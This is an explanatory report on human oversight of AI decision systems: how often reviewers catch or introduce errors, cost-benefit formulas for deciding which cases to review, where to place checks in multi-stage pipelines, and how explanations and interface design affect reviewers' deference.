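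An invented example shows how the mistakes combine. Suppose a radiologist thinks, before looking at the X-ray, that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The image contains a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. The AI then reports that pneumonia is fairly likely, but only because of the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 43 per cent. Treating the report as separate evidence of equal strength triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. A radiologist who gives the report only half weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of three, still arrives at about 57 per cent and so judges pneumonia more likely than not.

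In the researchers' model, counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate with AI than without it, but giving the AI too little weight cannot do so by itself.

This finding is compatible with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions far too often, because the two experiments measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues studied cases where the AI was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all cases. Someone can rely on an AI too little overall and still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. The format probably mattered too, since the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw a definite category after ten correct suggestions in a row, and those in the other experiment saw probabilities.

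Moehring described a similar result among fact-checkers in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. Even when an AI gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true, fact-checkers sometimes overrode it. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. They erred mainly by overestimating their own information, whereas the radiologists mainly underestimated the AI.

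In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested reviewers who had no special knowledge of the task that could make them overconfident. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each set of five pupils, participants chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could change it.

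When participants could not change the model's recommendations, they chose to use it 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendations raised this by seven percentage points, but it also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Human review therefore made people more willing to use an algorithm while making the results slightly worse, which is a mild version of what Green feared from oversight policies.

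The participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping them, but they chose poorly which ones to change. They adjusted 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 per cent of those with the largest errors, and when they did adjust the worst recommendations, they made smaller changes.

A likely explanation is that participants were given the same facts about each pupil as the model. The model makes its largest errors on pupils whose results are unusual for their background, and a reviewer can't identify those pupils from the profile. A reviewer with other information might do better. The loss of accuracy was also small, and participants got no feedback to learn from.

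### What 106 experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the results are relevant to human review.

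On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference, measured as Hedges' *g*, was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, with a slight correction for small samples. Researchers use it to combine experiments with different scales. If accuracy in a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

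This result does not show that AI makes people worse at their jobs, though people often read it that way. It compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and in many experiments that was the AI. People with AI did considerably better than people working alone, with a *g* of 0.64. In the same imaginary task, both averages would roughly fit an experiment in which people scored 76 per cent alone, the AI scored 85 per cent alone and the two together scored 83 per cent.

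Large benefits have also appeared outside the laboratory. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The workload also fell by 44 per cent.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do at least as well as the person alone. An organisation that could legally automate a decision should care about the first standard. The second is more relevant if the organisation has to keep a person in charge, because it is then deciding whether to give that person an AI.

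People and AI together beat either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at both. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

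The bird result is encouraging for human review. For the pair to reach 90 per cent, people must have caught at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who understands the task poorly has to rely on that same understanding to decide when to trust the AI.

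Results varied greatly between experiments, which the average doesn't show. Decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, showed losses, while tasks such as writing showed gains too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study lasted one session and had about 30 cases. Only ten of the papers included feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

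Results were somewhat better with feedback. Compared with the better of human or AI alone, *g* was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but both ranges of plausible values included zero. The Bayes factor for a difference was 2.36, so the data were a little more than twice as likely if feedback mattered than if it did not. Statisticians usually regard a factor below three as weak evidence. The evidence was stronger among studies that also explained the AI's output, with a Bayes factor of 21, although only 24 results combined explanations with feedback.

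None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so some other feature of the ten papers may explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation. If so, reviewers in many real settings would be at a disadvantage because they don't get it. For example, a nurse who confirms a refusal may never learn whether the patient needed the treatment.

### Whether reviewers catch discrimination

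Discrimination is harder to catch than a misread scan, because it may not be visible in any single case. A recruiter who sees a model rank one man above one woman cannot tell whether the model is biased or the man is better qualified.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues made the problem easier by telling reviewers about the bias. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

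One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The AI's preferences affected the outcome. Participants without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those with the generic AI tended to favour men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

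Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their overrides probably reduced the effect of the generic AI's bias, but would have reduced the effect of good advice just as much. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

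*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from real recruiting. It analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a CV database for suitable candidates and contact them. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of AI-recommended candidates, which they can use or skip.

The researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. If recruiters had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.79 among the candidates recruiters picked from the AI's list, so their choices removed some of the imbalance even before they searched for themselves. The ratio was 0.85 when recruiters looked at the list and then searched, and 0.81 when they skipped the list and only searched.

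Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. The vacancies in the two groups may therefore have differed in ways that affected the ratio, so the claim that people and AI together are fairer than people alone is rather uncertain. The evidence for an improvement on the AI's own list is stronger. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result. The ratio compares selection rates among all available CVs and does not show which candidates were best qualified, so it cannot be converted into a catch rate.

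People in the two studies had quite different tasks. The Danish recruiters did not see candidates' names, photographs or gender, and they could look for candidates the AI had not suggested. The professionals in the European experiment saw each applicant's gender, nationality and AI grade, and could only choose between two applicants. People may well correct more bias in the first situation, but neither study tested this.

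### Reviewing a much stronger AI

Many deployers now use AI that is far more accurate than the systems in these experiments, several of which were wrong in at least a quarter of cases. Suppose an insurer's model is right 99 per cent of the time and nurses review its decisions. Review would increase accuracy only if the share of errors the nurses caught was more than 99 times the share of correct decisions they overturned. Even nurses who caught every error would lower accuracy if they overturned more than 1 in 99 correct decisions.

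The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment changed about 18 per cent of correct suggestions. If they reviewed a 99 per cent accurate AI and changed its correct suggestions at that rate, their final decisions would be 82 per cent accurate. This estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because people would probably override the AI less often once they had seen how reliable it was. But they might also check less carefully and catch fewer errors. Because the rates of overriding and catching errors can both change with the AI under review, a deployer cannot apply the figures from one of these experiments to a different AI.

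The experiments were also too short to show how people handle rare errors. If an AI is 99 per cent accurate, most participants who each review 30 cases would see no errors. Observing 50 errors would require about 5,000 reviewed cases.

When AI was better than the people working with it, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. A later trial with a language model, reviewed by Sánchez, fits that pattern. In the trial, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Their median score was 74 per cent with conventional resources and 76 per cent when they could also use GPT-4, by now an old model. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on a scan, but that checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, but if it is right, reviewers will find it harder to judge an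 AI's conclusions as it takes on tasks that they could not do well themselves.

Average accuracy may be the wrong standard for some decisions. If a strong AI's few remaining errors include absurd or catastrophic ones that any competent person would notice, a reviewer could be worth having even if they introduced many small mistakes. These experiments mostly used plausible errors and gave no extra weight to missing a catastrophic one.

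Reviewers may also have information that the AI lacks. Clinical histories made the radiologists more accurate, even though the AI's predictions, on average, did not. A nurse who can phone the patient's doctor is better placed to catch an error than one who only rereads the file the model used.

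## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Reviewers miss some errors and introduce others, so sending more cases to a person can raise costs and leave more mistakes. Organisations generally do better to review the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong, if they can identify them. They also have to choose whether the person reviews a case before or after the decision takes effect.

### Before or after the decision takes effect

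An organisation can have people review every case before the decision takes effect, review only flagged cases, check a sample afterwards, or wait for someone to appeal.

Reviewing every case makes most sense when decisions are few, mistakes are serious and permanent, and waiting does little harm. A hospital that uses AI to help decide whether to remove a patient's kidney should have a doctor look at every case. An insurer with thousands of requests a week would need a large staff to do the same, and patients would wait longer for treatment. The Alan Turing Institute also warns that reviewers' attention declines as they tire, so high volumes can weaken the review.

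Reviewing only flagged cases keeps the check before the decision but applies it to fewer people. Some US states do this with SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. After caseworkers work out households' benefits, experienced colleagues check selected cases before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood (2026) reports in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that states lack the staff to check every case, and that many use statistical models to pick the riskiest ones. The drawback is that errors in unflagged cases take effect unreviewed.

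SNAP also checks cases after payment. Every month, state administrators draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine their files and interview them again. This comes too late to prevent a wrong payment, but a random sample includes the kinds of error that flags miss, so it gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. Sampling suits large numbers of small decisions that the organisation can correct later, though the correction may be incomplete. For example, a state can make up an underpayment, but the family may already have gone short of food.

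Samples must be large to show that errors are rare. Lonkar (2026) calculates in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that someone would have to check about 2,995 outputs without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. The number rises if errors tend to occur together, as they might in invoices from the same supplier.

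Review on appeal takes little staff time because only contested cases reach a reviewer. The person appealing may also supply facts that the AI never had. Appeals work best when the organisation can reverse the decision and the wait does little harm. But someone who wrongly receives a loan will not appeal, and most Medicare Advantage refusals go unchallenged.

An organisation can combine these options. An insurer could review refusals flagged as risky before sending them, check a sample of the others afterwards and hear appeals. If the sample contained many errors, the insurer would know that its flagging was poor.

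### What should trigger a review

Low model confidence or an unusual case suggests the AI is more likely to be wrong. A large sum of money, an irreversible effect or a vulnerable person means a mistake would do more harm.

Triggers based on harm are often easier to apply, because they do not depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability. An insurer, for example, knows what a treatment costs before anyone reads the request. Triggers based on vulnerability are harder to apply, since the organisation may need sensitive information to recognise it. In one of the Alan Turing Institute's examples, a recruiter reviews candidates from under-represented groups whenever an algorithm marks them for rejection, which is possible only if the employer knows who belongs to those groups.

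Unusual cases need their own trigger for human review. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where similar examples had different outcomes, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A model may be appropriately unsure about an ambiguous case but confident about a novel one, because its training included no similar cases that would have corrected its errors.

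Sending decisions to a person only when a model's confidence is low can miss many errors if the model is used somewhere it doesn't fit. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a model that predicts when the Columbia River in the north-western United States will be too warm for salmon. The model was right on 93 per cent of test days there. At ten other river stations it was wrong on between 34 and 83 per cent of days, yet a rule based on its confidence sent only 8 to 36 per cent of days to review. A separate check, which compared each day's measurements with the training data, flagged every day at all ten stations. This was a good warning that the model was unsuitable there, but it didn't help to choose which days to review first.

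A flag is more useful if it also shows the reviewer where to look. Chohlas-Wood simulated SNAP reviews using a risk score, which only ranks cases, and a hypothetical AI tool that points to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that do not match a payslip. Getting a state's payment error rate below 6 per cent, the level at which states will have to start paying part of the benefits, typically cost about seven times as much with the risk score alone as with both.

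Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking an AI flag takes five minutes and corrects 80 per cent of real errors, while an ordinary check takes ten minutes for each part of a case and succeeds half the time. Combined review remained cheaper in most places when these numbers changed, but nobody has shown that such a tool performs this well on real files. The tool would also miss income that an applicant never reported, which is one reason to keep the risk score.

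### Confidence, calibration and Chow's rule

The standard rule for using a model's confidence comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The model decides a case only if its chance of being wrong is smaller than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a review costs a fifth as much as an error, so the model decides the cases where it is more than 80 per cent sure and a person decides the rest.

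Chow's rule is the best possible rule if the probabilities are correct and the person makes no mistakes. Usually neither condition holds. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate.

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 60 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.6 are correct. Calibration alone does not make scores useful for choosing which cases to review. If a model is right 81 per cent of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.81, it is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers cannot use its scores to decide which answers to check.

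Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar result when they asked a small language model to rate its own answers, mostly to reading-comprehension questions. The ratings were among the best calibrated of the eight methods they tested, but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that used the model's internal state separated the two much better, although its scores were less well calibrated. At its standard cut-off, it let through 76 per cent of the correct answers, and 95 per cent of the answers it let through were correct. These figures imply that about 45 per cent of the answers left for review were wrong, compared with 19 per cent of all answers.

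A confidence threshold does not catch errors that the model makes confidently. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, put 532 yes-or-no factual questions to GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small model. It answered 36 per cent of them wrongly, and in more than half of those cases it reported a confidence of at least 0.8. If a deployer had sent only answers below 0.8 to a person, no one would have reviewed those errors.

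Models differ greatly in how well calibrated their confidence is. When *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested how well models predict their own refusals, Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, while 80 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors came at its highest confidence level. The task is unusual, so the ranking may not hold for loan applications or medical claims.

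A deployer might instead let the model decide when to ask for help. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's *Act or Escalate?* (2026), eight language models made predictions, with a hint about how accurate each prediction was likely to be, and then chose whether to act or pass the case to a person. GPT-5 mini tended to act once the likely accuracy passed about 53 per cent, but GPT-5 nano tended to act only above about 91 per cent. Replacing one model with another, even from the same vendor, could therefore greatly change how many cases reach reviewers.

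Imperfect confidence scores can still greatly reduce the amount of checking people have to do. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much AI output people would have to check in six kinds of financial document work to keep the remaining errors to 1 per cent. If the AI gave no confidence score, they would have to check everything. If it cited its sources and stated its confidence, they would have to check 49 per cent, although the error limit held in only 17 of 20 configurations. For summaries of long documents, the stated confidence was almost useless.

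Accuracy figures don't show how much review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule needs an adjustment for reviewers who make mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, *c* the catch rate, *w* the wrongful override rate, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *r* the cost of a review.

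A review prevents a loss of *L* if the AI is wrong and the reviewer catches the error, which has a probability of *p* × *c*. It causes a loss of *L* if the AI is right and the reviewer changes the answer to a wrong one, which has a probability of (1 − *p*) × *w*. The organisation pays *r* in either case. On average, a review is worthwhile if

*p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *L* − *r* > 0.

Lonkar derives a similar condition, with a single rate for all errors that remain after review. If the reviewer is perfect, *c* is 1 and *w* is 0, and the test becomes Chow's rule, which is to review if *p* is greater than *r* divided by *L*.

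Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions with an AI that gets 4 per cent of them wrong. A wrong decision costs €500 and a review costs €6. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly override 2 per cent of the correct decisions.

If the reviewers check every decision, they catch 240 of the 400 errors and save €120,000. But they also change 192 correct decisions to wrong ones, which costs €96,000, and their time costs €60,000. The company loses €36,000 compared with having no review at all.

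Now suppose the reviewers check only the 2,000 cases where the model is least confident, and these contain 60 per cent of the errors. They catch 144 errors, saving €72,000. They also change about 35 correct decisions to wrong ones, costing €17,600, and their time costs €12,000. The company's net gain is €42,400.

Solving the formula for *p* gives the break-even point:

*p* = (*r*/*L* + *w*) / (*c* + *w*) = (0.012 + 0.02) / 0.62 ≈ 5.2 per cent.

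The AI is wrong in 12 per cent of the flagged cases but only 2 per cent of the unflagged ones, which is why reviewing the unflagged cases loses money. Under Chow's rule, the break-even point would be 1.2 per cent, so reviewers would get many cases where they do more harm than good.

If the catch rate is 30 per cent, the break-even point rises to 10 per cent. Reviewing the flagged cases still pays, but only just:

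| Cases reviewed | Gain or loss if reviewers catch 60% | Gain or loss if reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | −€36,000 | −€96,000 |
| 2,000 least confident | +€42,400 | +€6,400 |
| 2,000 at random | −€7,200 | −€19,200 |

The flagged cases may contain a smaller share of the errors than the example assumes. In a test on financial questions in *Pinocchio* (2026), reviewers would have had to check the lowest-scored half of the answers to reach 83 per cent of the errors. But the example leaves a fair amount of room for a smaller share. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, reviewing the 2,000 flagged cases breaks even if they contain about 26 per cent of the errors, slightly more than the 20 per cent expected in a random selection. If the catch rate is 30 per cent, they must contain half of the errors for review to break even.

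Wrongful overrides matter more here than the reviewers' pay. Even if reviews were free, they would do more harm than good wherever the AI's chance of error was below 3.2 per cent. This limit is the same however large *L* is, so if both kinds of mistake cause the same loss, sending a very accurate AI's decisions to a person because they are high-value does not make sense.

### What the formula leaves out

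An uncaught error and a wrongful override often differ in cost, as with wrongly refused and wrongly approved treatment. If an uncaught error in the example still costs €500 but a wrongful override costs only €100, reviewing every case gains €40,800, while reviewing only the flagged cases gains €56,480.

The right threshold can also depend on what the AI has decided. In their river example, Yu and colleagues set the cost of missing a dangerously warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance is above 33 per cent. An insurer could similarly send refusals to review at a much lower chance of error than approvals.

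*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model decide only the cases it is confident about can improve average accuracy while widening the gap between groups of people. Because averages can hide this gap, a deployer would need to compare the groups' error rates among the cases that nobody reviews.

Some people have a right to a human review whatever it costs. If Article 22 of the GDPR entitles a loan applicant to human intervention, the bank must provide it even if it loses €6 on the review. People may also reasonably want someone to hear their side, even if the decision stays the same.

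The formula also treats each case separately. If a software update makes a model misread one kind of form, the model may get a thousand cases wrong in the same way. The first reviewer to notice could save the company far more than €500, because the company can then correct the rest. This is another reason to review a random sample, since the model may assign high confidence to all thousand.

Reviews also affect later work. When reviewers are busy, each extra case delays the others, so *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a penalty for congestion, which means a case needs a higher risk of error to justify review. But reviews also give people practice and can provide feedback that improves the AI. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that the review that helps most today may therefore not be best for the organisation in the long run.

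### Where in a workflow to put the check

Many AI systems work in stages, each using the output of the one before, so errors can build up quickly. If each of ten stages is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, only about 60 per cent of cases finish without an error. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a ten-stage system for reviewing medical research, gives this figure but calls it too pessimistic, partly because people correct some errors along the way.

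In *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, presented at the ISPOR Europe health-economics conference in November 2026, Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues compared expert reviews at different stages of an AI workflow that prepares evidence on cancer drugs. Of the 100 intermediate outputs they examined, 40 contained errors, 14 of them serious. A review of the final output left 24 errors, one of them serious. A review midway left 14, none serious, and reviews at each important stage left no errors.

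The researchers, who all work at the research firm Evalueserve, decided in advance which errors each check could reasonably catch, rather than measuring what reviewers caught. The perfect score for reviewing every important stage therefore largely reflects their assumptions. That option also took more of the experts' time, and the final review did almost as well as the others on serious errors.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured detection directly, but with automatic checks instead of people. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the output of the first of four AI stages that turned company filings into a financial report. A check after the first stage caught 75 per cent of them, and checks after each of the first three stages caught 77 per cent in total. With these checks, 16 per cent of the errors survived into the final report, compared with 58 per cent when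 the only check came at the end.

Early checks probably worked better because later stages turn a number that anyone could look up into a calculation, and then into a confidently worded paragraph. But the experiment's design strongly favoured early checks, since all the errors were present from the first stage and the final check could detect errors but not correct them. An early check cannot catch a mistake that a later stage introduces.

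The best evidence with a real reviewer comes from a small experiment on CVs. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026), an AI rewrote CVs for particular jobs, then wrote interview questions from them. Before the AI wrote the questions, a reviewer checked the rewritten CVs against the facts, which cut unsupported claims from 6.9 to 2.8 per CV. The reviewer removed every invented name or contact detail but only about half of the plausible new claims.

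Telling the AI not to add unsupported facts worked better overall. It left 0.9 unsupported claims per CV, without any reviewer. Takano was the only reviewer and did not combine the review with the stricter instructions. The experiment also had a second check, after the interview questions, which Takano did not test by itself. Still, a deployer should probably try to prevent errors in the early stages before paying someone to look for them.

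Involving people early can also do harm. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an AI assistant based on a now outdated model for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Letting them edit the assistant's plan before it acted helped when the plan was flawed, but on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

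## Designing the review so that the reviewer can disagree

Once an organisation has chosen which cases to review, it has to set up the job so that reviewers can disagree with the AI when they should. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer is effective only under four conditions:

- causal power: the reviewer can change the outcome;
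- epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough to recognise a problem and to know what would fix it;
- self-control: the reviewer can reach a decision freely and act on it, which exhaustion or wandering attention may prevent;
- fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to do the job properly.

These conditions come from philosophy, law and psychology rather than measured catch rates. They are partly true by definition, since a reviewer who misses an error did not know enough to recognise it. They are most useful for working out why a review fails. If nurses miss errors because they never see the patient's record, giving them more time will not help much.

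### Power to change the outcome

The insurer's nurse has this power if no refusal takes effect until the nurse decides, and the nurse can approve the treatment without asking a manager. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the reviewer a choice. The EDPS describes a similar problem in the UK in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, but Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

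Small obstacles can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. If confirming a refusal takes one click but overriding it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, a nurse with a long queue has a good reason to confirm. Sterz and colleagues expect that some reviewers who must report every override will accept an output they doubt because they cannot explain their doubts well. Asking for the same short reason for either decision removes this incentive to confirm, though it adds time to every confirmation.

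A nurse who can change only individual cases may have to correct the same mistake every day. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the AI or the way people use it. If the model keeps misreading one hospital's forms, the nurse needs a way to report this to someone who can stop the model from handling them.

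Giving reviewers more power does not always improve decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that give the reviewer a short list of answers with a known probability of including the right one. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list. This restriction prevents some wrongful overrides, but it also prevents the reviewer from giving the right answer when the list omits it.

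### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to read the case with that answer in mind, which psychologists call anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high reoffending score and then pays more attention to the facts that fit it.

Designers can instead have reviewers complete their own assessment before they see the AI's, as in *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents. The tool then shows the two assessments side by side and highlights the differences.

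Designers can also show the AI's answer only on request, but this offers little protection if most reviewers ask for it. In the trial of doctors who had taken an AI course, about 70 per cent chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The AI can also give no recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against a prediction and leaves the conclusion to the person. This takes more effort from reviewers, who may prefer to be given a recommendation. It suits rare, serious decisions better than reviewing hundreds of insurance refusals a day.

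The insurer must also decide whether to show the nurse the patient's full record or the AI's summary of it. The summary is quicker to read but may leave out details the model missed, while finding the right page in the record may take most of the time available. DOCUEVAL attaches excerpts from the source document to the AI's conclusions, so that reviewers can check them without repeating the whole evaluation. Excerpts help reviewers catch false statements but not omissions, because the AI cannot quote a line it missed. The nurse therefore needs the full record as well, preferably searchable.

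If the nurses rarely open the record, or their written reasons repeat the summary's wording, they are probably reviewing the summary instead of the case.

### Explanations can increase deference

Many organisations expect explanations to help reviewers spot bad recommendations. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without AI and 12 with a simulated AI recommendation, which was wrong in a third of the 12. Five specialists had rated each drug as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

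| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with an uninformative explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Only the explanation based on the patient's history produced a score significantly below the score without AI. The range of plausible scores with this explanation overlaps with the range for wrong advice without an explanation, so the experiment does not clearly show that explanations increased deference, only that they failed to protect clinicians from bad advice.

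*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment led by Harvard Business School researchers, provides stronger evidence of deference. The researchers asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 real entries to a competition for ideas on fairer healthcare. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons for it.

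The explanations made no significant difference on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts. On subjective criteria, screeners followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. Expert screeners were as susceptible as the others. Whether a treatment is "necessary" is also partly a matter of judgement, so a fluent written explanation may influence the insurer's nurses most in the cases that depend on their own judgement.

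Following the AI more closely did not lead to better decisions. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 screening decisions. It found that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but that adding explanations to the recommendations did not improve decision quality. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a 2026 version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions, and explanations led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have passed. The panel's view is a reasonable standard, but experts can disagree about which ideas are promising.

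The screeners' mouse clicks suggest that some people used the AI's output critically. Those who clicked more on its objective reasons for rejecting an entry overrode it more often, especially when they were shown an explanation. Reading closely may have revealed the AI's mistakes, or people who already doubted the AI may have looked harder for a reason to overrule it.

Making an explanation more persuasive is unlikely to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasiveness made no meaningful difference to accuracy. An exploratory analysis in the same paper suggested that more persuasive explanations made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Showing the AI's reasoning is also a risk when the reviewer has information the AI lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found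 that people who saw an AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what only they knew.

Explanations can still help if they show the reviewer something they could not otherwise see. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found in experiments that people acting as lenders overrode an AI more often when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in parole decisions too, though both the recommendations and the explanations were simulated. For the insurer, a useful explanation would probably give the rule that the patient supposedly fails and the relevant page of the record, without arguing for refusal.

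### Thinking first, and warnings

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. A system might impose a short wait or ask for the reviewer's own answer first. Researchers proposed it to counter anchoring, because people who have already formed a view can compare it with the AI's. Sterz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that making people think about a case for a while seemed to partly counter anchoring, although people liked the system less.

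Newer evidence is less encouraging. Answering first did not help participants in the small heart-sound experiment, so an insurer should not rely on it to raise the catch rate. It may still be worth using on some cases, because it gives reviewers practice and records what they thought before the AI influenced them.

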